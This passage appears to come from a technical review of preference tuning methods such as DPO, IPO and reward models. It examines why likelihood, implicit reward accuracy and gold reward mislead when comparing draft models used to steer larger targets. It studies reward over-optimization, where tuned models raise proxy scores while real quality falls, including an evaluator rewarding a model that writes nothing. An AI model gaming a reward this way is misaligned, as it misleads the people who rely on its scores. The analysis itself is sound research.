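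The likelihood of the correct answers on those tasks was a better guide to accuracy than the likelihood of the chosen responses in the training data. Per token, the log-probability of the correct answers fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting, which ranks the tasks in the same order as their losses in accuracy. But the size of the fall was misleading, because the typical token of a correct tool call became about a third as likely while accuracy dropped only 3.5 points. Yuan tested one model on three narrow tasks and did not run a comparison without the SFT term, so the cause of the damage remains unclear.

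Removing pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods doesn't reliably help. When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) discarded such pairs in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, the length-corrected win rate went from 9.7% to 9.4% for one Mistral model and from 32.6% to 32.9% for one Llama model. They then used the discarded pairs to test small random changes to the model, and built updates from the changes that raised the chosen response's likelihood and lowered the rejected one's. This raised the length-corrected win rate of all four models tested by 1 to 3 points. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, one of the four fell from 14.2% to 10.5%, perhaps because its responses were shorter and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

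### Quality peaks at an intermediate likelihood

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models that assign higher likelihood to the chosen responses also write better responses. They tuned Command R models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with three losses, using six settings for each. The losses were DPO, which keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap; and a hinge loss, whose main term stops widening the gap at a threshold. A reward model scored the tuned models' responses to 433 prompts and those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the difference in scores gave a win probability.

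Win probability peaked at an intermediate chosen likelihood. A quadratic curve fitted the results with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% less for the larger one, which is a substantial improvement even though a quadratic always fits at least as well as a line. The best models did not combine the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood. In DPO and IPO runs, very wide gaps between the two likelihoods coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, likewise found that Llama-2-7B did worse on logic questions at settings that gave a larger DPO margin.

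Shi and colleagues attribute the peak in quality to diversity. A model with slightly lower chosen likelihood depends less on the wording of its training data and produces more varied text, which helps with unfamiliar prompts. If the likelihood falls further, the text becomes too random or shifts toward tokens people don't want.

Such a peak could also explain why chosen likelihood didn't match gold reward in Li and colleagues' comparison. But the three checkpoints per model could fall anywhere on the curve, so their data can't confirm the peak.

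Chosen likelihood keeps falling both before and after a DPO run reaches its peak win probability, so it can't be used to tell when the peak has passed. Shi and colleagues suggest tracking the ten most probable tokens at each position instead. One warning sign is a fall in the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training lowers the probability of the chosen response's token from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. Its likelihood falls throughout, but the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 and then falls back to 0.72, because the other token now has a probability of 0.8. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall when win probability peaked.

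The warning sign was different in the hinge runs, where entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell as win probability declined. The model was choosing unlikely tokens more often, which can cause problems such as switching languages mid-response.

Both signs are changes within one training run. Shi and colleagues don't give a level of entropy or top-ten probability that separates good models from bad ones, and for some prompts, such as a request for a random number, a model should spread probability widely across possible answers. Their evidence on quality also comes from a single reward model.

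### Ranking accuracy mostly reflects the reference model

Comparing the likelihoods of the two responses doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on several common preference datasets and found that most preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. To see how much better they could have done, Chen and colleagues derived the score of a model that optimizes the DPO objective perfectly:

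idealized ranking accuracy = share of pairs with [ref(chosen) / ref(rejected)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β) > 1

Let p be the share of people who prefer the chosen response. Suppose p is 0.75 for each of four pairs and β is 0.1, so the second factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the reference model ranks one pair correctly but makes the rejected response 50, 20,000 and 500 million times as likely as the chosen one in the other three, perfect tuning corrects the first two errors but not the third, raising ranking accuracy from 25% to 75%. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 9 and accuracy stays at 25%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 3.5 billion and accuracy reaches 100%.

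Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, while its idealized accuracy had a median of 99% over a range of β values. The objective therefore allows much higher accuracy than training achieves. The idealized figure may be too high where only a few people rated each pair, because a unanimous choice then counts as near certainty.

This is partly because DPO can reduce its loss a great deal without correcting any rankings. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one by c, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). In the earlier example, where c was 10 and β was 0.1, training left the loss at 0.513, but correcting the ranking required a loss below 0.313. With c = 50, the threshold would be 0.007. The log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by that much, and Chen and colleagues found that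 the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. It mostly widened the margin on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. A draft model therefore largely inherits its ranking accuracy from its reference model.

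Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 500 responses at various points in training. While the model's weights were still close to the reference model's, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still improving during this decline, so it could not be used to detect it. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

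### The likelihood of a model's own text measures confidence

When a model samples from its own distribution, the average log-probability of its responses equals the negative entropy of that distribution. This average depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which responses receive them. A model that writes a good response 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time has an average of −0.33, and so does a model with those percentages reversed.

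DPO can increase this confidence without improving the text. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one the model was already most confident about. The average likelihood of generated text then rises even if that response is poor. Lowering the sampling temperature can also raise this average without changing the model.

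Searching for more likely text within one model can help up to a point. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. On 256 Reddit summarization prompts, keeping five partial responses raised a DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over keeping one. Keeping more than five made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate. Because the experiment compares texts from the same model, it gives even less reason to think that likelihood can rank different models.

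### How response length distorts likelihood

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens avoids penalizing long responses, but it can reward padding. Suppose a 10-token response has a total log-probability of −15, or −1.5 per token. Adding a 30-token stock closing, with a probability of 0.9 for each token, lowers the total to about −18 but raises the average to about −0.45. The typical token probability rises from 0.22 to 0.64, though the added text may be useless.

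Some studies use the total log-likelihood of a response, and others use the average per token. For DPO and IPO, Shi and colleagues trained on totals but reported averages. They found no significant correlation between average chosen likelihood and the length of the model's output (−0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger), so longer answers alone probably don't explain their peak. Yuan also trained on averages. With β = 0.5, Yuan's preference margin of about 7 corresponds to a difference of 14 per token, or 1,400 in total between two 100-token responses. Margins based on totals therefore can't be compared directly with margins based on averages.

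Numerical precision can also affect the margin. Yuan measured a margin of about 7 on the 4-bit version of the model used in training, but about 3 with the same tuning on the full-precision model. A fair comparison of two drafts needs the same precision as well as the same length convention.

### What likelihood is still useful for

Likelihood can reveal a draft model that has lost basic fluency. A model that gives very low probability to ordinary, well-written text is probably damaged or was trained on something very different. Once a model is fluent, higher likelihood doesn't mean better responses.

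Likelihood helps check whether a draft is compatible with its target, as long as both models score the same text. But acceptance depends on how much their probabilities overlap at each token, which can differ between two drafts with the same average likelihood. In SSS, the acceptance rule uses the SFT draft's probabilities, so the DPO draft's likelihoods alone can't predict the acceptance rate.

Finally, models with higher likelihood tend to recall facts better. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models that gave higher likelihood to the chosen responses scored better on two sets of trivia questions, both when the researchers counted matching words and when GPT-4o judged the answers. Factual recall matters less in a draft model than in a model that works alone, because a much larger target model can supply most of the facts.

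## Why does implicit reward accuracy say little about what a model writes?

Implicit reward accuracy is the share of response pairs in which tuning multiplied the probability of the better response by a larger factor than that of the worse one. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either response, so a model can score almost perfectly and never produce a good one. The score also depends heavily on the wording of the pairs and may not hold for text from another model. Implicit rewards can still improve a model when they rank responses that it generates.

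### Recognizing an answer without being able to write it

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on a puzzle about graphs (sets of points joined by lines). A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed one, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't.

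After training, implicit reward accuracy was 100% on the training pairs and 99.3% on the test pairs. A separate reward model built on the same Pythia-1B reached 98.0% on the test pairs. Yet the tuned model generated no correct cycles for any graph in either set.

Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen in any task where responses are either correct or incorrect. Suppose every correct response must have an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Some model meets this requirement while also satisfying

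tuned(correct) ≤ ref(correct) × exp(δ / β)

where each side uses the total probability of all correct responses. One way to build such a model is to multiply the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the incorrect ones alone, and divide everything by the new total. The division lowers every log-ratio equally, so the gap in implicit reward is still δ. The new total is at least one, so the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

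With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.4, that factor is about 55. If the reference model writes a correct cycle once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model could rank every pair correctly and still need about 18 billion attempts to write one.

The problem affects easy tasks too, because a pair counts as correct however small its margin is. With a margin of 0.01, the factor is only 1.1, so a model that used to write good responses 20% of the time could reach 100% accuracy while writing them 21.6% of the time.

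*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* adds that DPO's derivation assumes the optimal model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and that this assumption fails when the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough.

Researchers still use implicit reward accuracy as evidence that DPO worked. *AgenticGen* (2026), a paper on generating video advertisements, reports that average accuracy rose from 50.18% after SFT to 57.41% after DPO. The first figure measures how well the SFT model's likelihood ranks responses, while the second measures how well the DPO model's implicit reward ranks them. The second figure suggests that the model learned something from DPO about which responses performed better in business terms, but it doesn't show that the tuned model writes better responses.

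A draft model that can't write the answer may still be useful, since the large model writes much of the response. If the large model finds a correct cycle in one attempt out of ten, a draft that recognizes cycles could pick it out of a batch of complete routes. The draft would be much less useful for steering the large model one token at a time. A perfectly tuned draft's ratio for an unfinished response reflects the average reward factor over the draft's own completions. Almost none of those completions are correct cycles here, so the ratio would stay close to one for most of the route and provide hardly any guidance.

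### Accuracy doesn't follow win rate during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared implicit reward accuracy with win rate across 63 combinations of model size, loss and β. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC) and seven values of β. They tuned the models, after SFT on the same task, for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with human-written ones at four points during the pass and at its end.

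Win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model up to a point and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence did best after only a quarter of the data and got worse from there. IPO was less prone to this decline. A good fit for the results was

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump more than this particular formula. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar humps when they tuned Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the source of the preferences that Li and colleagues taught their drafts.

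With DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. With IPO, the two had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. Models of the same size showed no discernible relationship between them. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

Accuracy may help show that a 6.9-billion-parameter model is better than a 1-billion-parameter one, but few people would doubt that anyway. Choosing among checkpoints or training settings for one draft means comparing models of the same size, and accuracy was no use for such comparisons in these experiments. That fits the poor match between accuracy and gold reward in Li and colleagues' nine drafts, although their accuracy column may not measure implicit reward at all.

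Small models also over-optimized more readily. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones, had a lower win rate, and began to over-optimize almost immediately. To test whether the models relied on a shortcut, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicted the preference shift. Length explained more of the variation in this shift for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

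Li and colleagues' drafts are two to eight times smaller than the smallest of these models. If the trend continues down to that size, their implicit rewards could depend even more on length. A draft that has learned a bias toward long responses gives a lower probability to the token that ends a response, and steering lowers that token's probability in the target too.

Removing the length bias doesn't solve the whole problem. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, it still over-optimized, and at low KL divergence its win rate was lower than without the penalty.

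They attribute over-optimization to preference data covering so few of the possible responses that many different models fit the data equally well. To see where the probability goes, they trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three example paths for SFT and one preference pair. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the training data, which a measure based only on the preference pair can't detect. The results of repeated DPO runs were also noisy.

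### Why a separate reward head generalizes better

A separate reward model usually starts from the same kind of language model but adds a reward head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. It can train on the same preference pairs with the same loss as DPO, so that only the way of computing the reward differs. Even then, the reward head is usually more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar text.

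Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with a reward head, using Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. The two were about equal on new pairs from the training dataset, where the reward head was ahead in 52% of experiments, but on other datasets the head was ahead in more than 90%. Across five settings where the data differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It did worse both when only the prompts changed and when only the source of the responses changed.

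A 3% drop in implicit reward accuracy is modest, and it may matter little if this accuracy predicts poorly what a model writes. But the same weakness affects steering, because the draft steers the target through its implicit reward.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also found lower validation accuracy for DPO's implicit reward than for a reward head, across three sizes of Pythia and four random seeds. One cause they suspected is that the reward head's loss applies only to the final token, while DPO's applies to every token. Another is that DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to change the reward by a large amount, which a reward head can do easily.

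Razin and colleagues tested related explanations by training reward heads on the representations of all the tokens in a response, and by training implicit rewards without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap. The Hamiltonian experiment is also evidence against the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them.

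They argue instead that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. A training step changes a reward head's score for a new response according to how closely the response's internal representation resembles those of the chosen and rejected responses. Since these representations capture meaning, the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too. An implicit reward comes from token probabilities, so making a word in the chosen response more likely takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. Making a word in the rejected response less likely makes its synonyms more likely. Training can therefore lower the reward of a good paraphrase and raise that of a bad one.

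Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained several small models to prefer agreement. Reward heads and implicit rewards both reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the reward heads still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. This is far below chance and means that they almost always ranked the disagreeing response higher.

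The gap was smaller on ordinary data and sometimes reversed. The next table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a general chat dataset, and RewardMATH is a set of math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
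| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On math and code, the implicit rewards trained on chat were about 10 points more accurate than the reward heads, so implicit rewards are not always at a disadvantage. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons for future work. The implicit rewards were also more accurate on math and code than on new chat pairs like those they had trained on, which suggests that accuracy depends a lot on how easy the pairs are. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect with reward heads, whose 1-billion-parameter version scored 51% on one batch of human comparisons and 77% on another.

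*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using a benchmark of 1,097 cases. Each case has four responses in different styles, with prompts that each make one of them the best choice. For example, one prompt might call for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation for teenagers. Zhou and Li compared a reward head and a DPO model that share a Llama 3.1 8B base.

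| | Chance | DPO implicit reward | Reward head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice between two responses | 50% | 55.38% | 62.68% |
| Correct choice among four responses | 25% | 31.07% | 39.26% |

The implicit reward was only slightly better than chance on either test. A second DPO model, Zephyr, did slightly worse. Yet when Zhou and Li reworded the prompts without changing the request, the two DPO models kept the same ranking of all four responses in 56% and 59% of cases, more often than most of the other models in their main comparison. Stable but inaccurate rankings suggest that these models' rankings depended more on the responses than on what the prompt asked for.

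The benchmark covers only style, and language models wrote all its prompts and responses. Zhou and Li did not test whether a reward model with a higher score leads to a better language model. The best of the 24 systems they evaluated picked the correct response out of four only 49.27% of the time.

This dependence on wording is a particular concern when a small draft model steers a large one. The large model may phrase a good answer in a way that the draft would not and that does not appear in the draft's training data. A draft that learned to favor certain phrases could then steer the large model away from an equally good or better response.

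### Whole-response accuracy doesn't test individual tokens

DPO training compares total rewards for complete responses, but token-by-token steering uses the reward of each token separately. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the training labels equally well. If a correct response has a total implicit reward of 1, one draft model could assign it to the step that solved the problem and another to a stock phrase at the end. Both would have the same implicit reward accuracy, but they would steer the target model differently.

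Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a model close in size to the largest of Li and colleagues' drafts. They measured how well implicit rewards detected mistakes in individual steps of mathematical reasoning. A DPO-trained reward scored 27.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on solutions containing a mistake with accuracy on correct solutions. A new version, which they trained to predict from each partial response whether the final answer would be correct, scored 39.1.

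The new version also chose better among complete responses, but the gain was much smaller, from 25.1% to 28.1%. A test on complete responses would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning with the DPO version's reward led to an average score of 14.0, compared with 16.3 for the new version's.

The new version still uses the log-ratio of a tuned model to its reference model, so the poor results come at least partly from how DPO trains that ratio. Drafts might steer better if training also covered unfinished responses. But Gao and colleagues tested the new version only on reasoning tasks with a clear right answer, and did not use it to steer a larger model.

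### Implicit rewards can still improve a model

Despite these problems, a DPO model's implicit reward can be good enough to train the model further. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO model write 16 responses to each prompt. With no person or outside model judging the responses, they labeled the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on these pairs.

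After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a model based on Llama 3 8B. Further training on the original preference data raised the Llama model to only 22.5% at most and lowered Zephyr to about 5% after two rounds.

The method needed two corrections. The first was a length penalty. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and training Zephyr on those labels alone for one round raised its win rate by less than a point, to 13.3%. With the penalty, the win rate reached 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4%. The second correction was to mix in some of the original preference data, and an equal mix worked best for Zephyr. Even with both corrections, the models stopped improving after about three rounds.

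A separate reward head can work better than the implicit reward in this kind of training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds with Gemma-2B, starting from a DPO model with a win rate of 10.1%. The win rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with a reward head.

On a model's own text, however, the implicit reward may have an advantage. Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the better response in each of 500 pairs that Zephyr had written. Zephyr's implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice in 69.8% of the pairs. A reward head trained on the same preference data matched it in 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 preference pairs in 65.6%.

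This comparison favors the implicit reward because the pairs came from the set built by choosing the responses with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit rewards. That reward separates these responses most clearly, while a reward head might score some of them similarly. The 7-point lead is about 2.5 standard errors if the two sets of errors are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the lead would probably be smaller on pairs picked at random.

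### Why ranking the target's own responses is different

Even if a model rarely writes a good response on its first attempt, ranking several attempts accurately and keeping the best can produce good text. If a model writes a good response 10% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one about 81% of the time, so a reward that always ranks the best response first would raise the share of good output from 10% to 81%. The theorem on Hamiltonian cycles implies that a model with the same reward could still write a good response on only 11% of first attempts. But choosing can't help if none of the responses is good, which is why a strong target is valuable even when the draft that ranks its responses is weak.

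Success then depends on telling apart the responses the target actually writes. Old preference pairs may test other distinctions. In an invented example, 80% of the old pairs compare a polite response with an insulting one, and the other 20% compare an accurate answer with a vague one. The target never writes insults. It gives an accurate answer 30% of the time and a vague one 70% of the time.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
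|---|---|---|
| Polite versus insulting | Always correct | Correct half the time |
| Accurate versus vague | Always wrong | Always correct |
| Implicit reward accuracy on old pairs | 80% | 60% |
| Accurate answers after choosing from four target responses | 0.8% | 76% |

Draft A has the higher accuracy but makes the target much worse. It chooses an accurate answer only when all four responses are accurate. Draft B chooses one whenever there is one, and its mistakes about insults never matter. Real drafts won't differ so neatly, but newer targets seldom make some mistakes that were common in older preference data. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter guides could improve much stronger models in weak-to-strong search.

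*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards. It proves for a simplified model that reward errors have little effect on training if they concern responses the model was very unlikely to write at the start. Some errors even help. If the model often writes a mediocre response, training can get stuck on it, and a reward that wrongly gives it a low score can push the model toward something better.

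Shang and colleagues then adjusted ranking accuracy to reflect how harmful each error would be for a particular model. The adjusted versions usually correlated better with that model's quality after training, across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, though some correlations were still weak. The study concerns separate reward models in reinforcement learning, so it supports the general principle more than any specific measure for draft models.

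Very unlikely text can also distort the implicit reward itself, because a log-ratio doesn't depend on how common a token was originally. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million gives a log-ratio of 4.6, although the model will still almost never write it. Raising another token's probability from 30% to 60% changes the output a great deal but gives a log-ratio of only 0.7. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) encountered this problem when using the difference between two base models as an implicit reward, and addressed it by giving less weight to tokens with low probability under both models. Ranking the target's own responses has a similar effect without explicit weighting, since they seldom contain text to which the target assigns very low probability.

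Part of Zephyr's advantage in judging its own responses may not carry over to a small draft that judges a large target's responses. Zephyr assigns high probability to the words in its own responses, but a target may use wording that its draft would seldom produce. Two drafts that are equally accurate on old pairs could therefore rank the target's text unequally well, and the same draft could work well with one target and poorly with another.

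## How far can gold reward be trusted?

Gold reward is true by definition only when the evaluator's scores define what counts as good, as they did in the experiment that gave the measure its name. In the SSS experiments, the evaluator is another learned model, trained on the same human comparisons as the drafts, so it can reward biases it shares with them. Its scores can help compare similar systems, but they don't measure how close a system is to the aligned target. In a 2026 study, one evaluator gave a win rate above 70% to a model that no longer produced any text.

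### Where the term comes from

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much quality suffers when a language model is optimized too hard against an imperfect reward model. Because this would have required a huge number of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

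Gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Gold reward is measured relative to the starting model. With best-of-N, it peaks at distance d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the win rates of DPO models.

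Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for N = 10 and 6 for N = 1,000.

Larger proxies remained more reliable under optimization, and proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the same proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overestimated its gains by almost the same amount. If steering works similarly, a stronger target won't be less vulnerable to flaws in a small draft's preferences. However, this comparison covered only two model sizes.

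Coste, Anwar and colleagues also use a large reward model in place of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes simulated annotators for control tasks that choose according to the task's own reward. The gold reward can't be wrong in such experiments, but they don't show whether people would like the results. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Even human labels can differ from what people want, for example when a rater picks a response that only appears to do what was asked.

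### An evaluator trained on the same data as the drafts

In the work of Li and colleagues, by contrast, people rather than the evaluator created the labels, and both the drafts and the evaluator learned from them. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, this would be like judging one proxy by another proxy's score.

The drafts are supposed to learn the preferences in HH-RLHF, so it makes sense to score them with an evaluator trained on the same dataset. But the drafts and the evaluator can also learn the same accidental patterns. If raters often chose responses with a certain tone or opening phrase, a draft may learn to produce it and the evaluator to reward it, whether or not it makes a response better.

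A simple model shows how much a bias shared by the draft and the evaluator could inflate gold reward. Suppose the draft's score for a response is the sum of the response's true quality, the shared bias and the draft's own error. The evaluator's score is the sum of the same quality, the same bias and its own error. These components are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If steering selects responses that the draft scores 3 points above average, then on average 1 point comes from quality, 1 from the shared bias and 1 from the draft's error. The evaluator's score therefore rises by 2 points on average, twice the real improvement, whereas the score of an evaluator without the shared bias would rise by 1.

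Nobody has measured the size of the shared bias in SSS. An evaluator trained on different human comparisons would help, but Gao and colleagues warn that reward models can be substantially correlated. Many datasets also share biases, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Why did the tuned models score lower than SSS?

To test whether SSS approaches the aligned target, Li and colleagues compared it with two versions of Llama-3-8B that other developers had tuned.

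| Llama-3-8B version | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Tuned with DPO | 4.85 |
| Tuned with PPO | 5.62 |
| Untuned | 5.63 |
| Untuned, steered by SSS | 6.14 |

The explanation from Li and colleagues, that trained models only approximate the optimum, doesn't account for the two tuned models scoring no higher than the untuned model. The untuned model has a KL penalty of zero, so any model that does better on the tuning objective must have a higher average reward. If the gold evaluator's score is the reward, both tuned models do worse on that objective than the untuned model.

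The most likely explanation is that the developers tuned these models for something else. Li and colleagues downloaded both models from Hugging Face and don't say what preference data the models were tuned on. A model tuned on newer chat data might write in a style that people like but that an evaluator trained on HH-RLHF scores poorly.

The test conditions may also have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. Responses stopped at 128 tokens, which could cut off a model that had learned to write long, structured answers. A tuned model can also perform badly if the prompt doesn't match its training format, and the paper doesn't describe the format. Or the tuning itself may have damaged the models, as DPO sometimes does.

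Chance is a less convincing explanation for the DPO result. The DPO model scored 0.78 below the untuned model, which would be more than three standard errors if individual scores on the 300 prompts had a standard deviation of 3. SSS's lead of 0.52 over the PPO model would be about two standard errors. But the discrepancies in the control runs suggest that the errors may be larger than this calculation assumes.

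A fairer test would be to tune Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with DPO, using the same β as for the draft. The tuned model's gold reward would still be only part of the evidence, because the aligned target doesn't have the highest possible reward.

### Higher reward can mean being further from the aligned target

The earlier example of a dull and a good response shows why. The dull response has a reward of 0, the good one a reward of 1, and β is 1.

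| Model | Chance of good response | Average reward | KL divergence from untuned | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Aligned target | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Always writes the good response | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |

The last model has more than twice the aligned target's reward, but it does worse on the objective than the untuned model. Users might well prefer it, but only if the reward were perfect.

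Ranking methods by gold reward alone can't identify which is closest to the aligned target distribution. Best-of-10, TreeBoN and CARDS all scored higher than SSS on Llama-3-8B, so they would all count as closer to the target if a higher gold reward meant a better approximation.

Reporting the KL divergence alongside the reward would make the comparison meaningful. In the last column, each system falls short of the aligned target by exactly β times its KL divergence from that target. This shortfall is 0.90 for the model that always writes the good response. The aligned target's value is usually unknown, but it is the same for every system, so the system with the highest value is closest to the target.

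Li and colleagues report no KL divergences, but a user of SSS could estimate them. The probabilities of the target and the two drafts determine how likely SSS is to produce each token, and the user can compare that with the target's own probability. Even with these estimates, the user would have to express β in the evaluator's units, which are arbitrary, and the result would still depend on the evaluator being right.

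### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the response that the label prefers. Li and colleagues give no accuracy for their evaluator. Several studies have tested how much one can tell from a reward model's accuracy about the models it helps to produce.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they calculated the gain in gold reward from optimizing the other model, as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was informative, but reward models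 with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

Taking the test responses from the model being optimized did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.65, in the PPO runs but fell to 0.64 for best-of-N. Including more responses per prompt helped a little in both cases.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *RewardBench 2*, in which the reward model has to find the one correct response among four. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT to each prompt, with prompts that included math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

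The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, four of which are shown in the table. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
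| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, weaker settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

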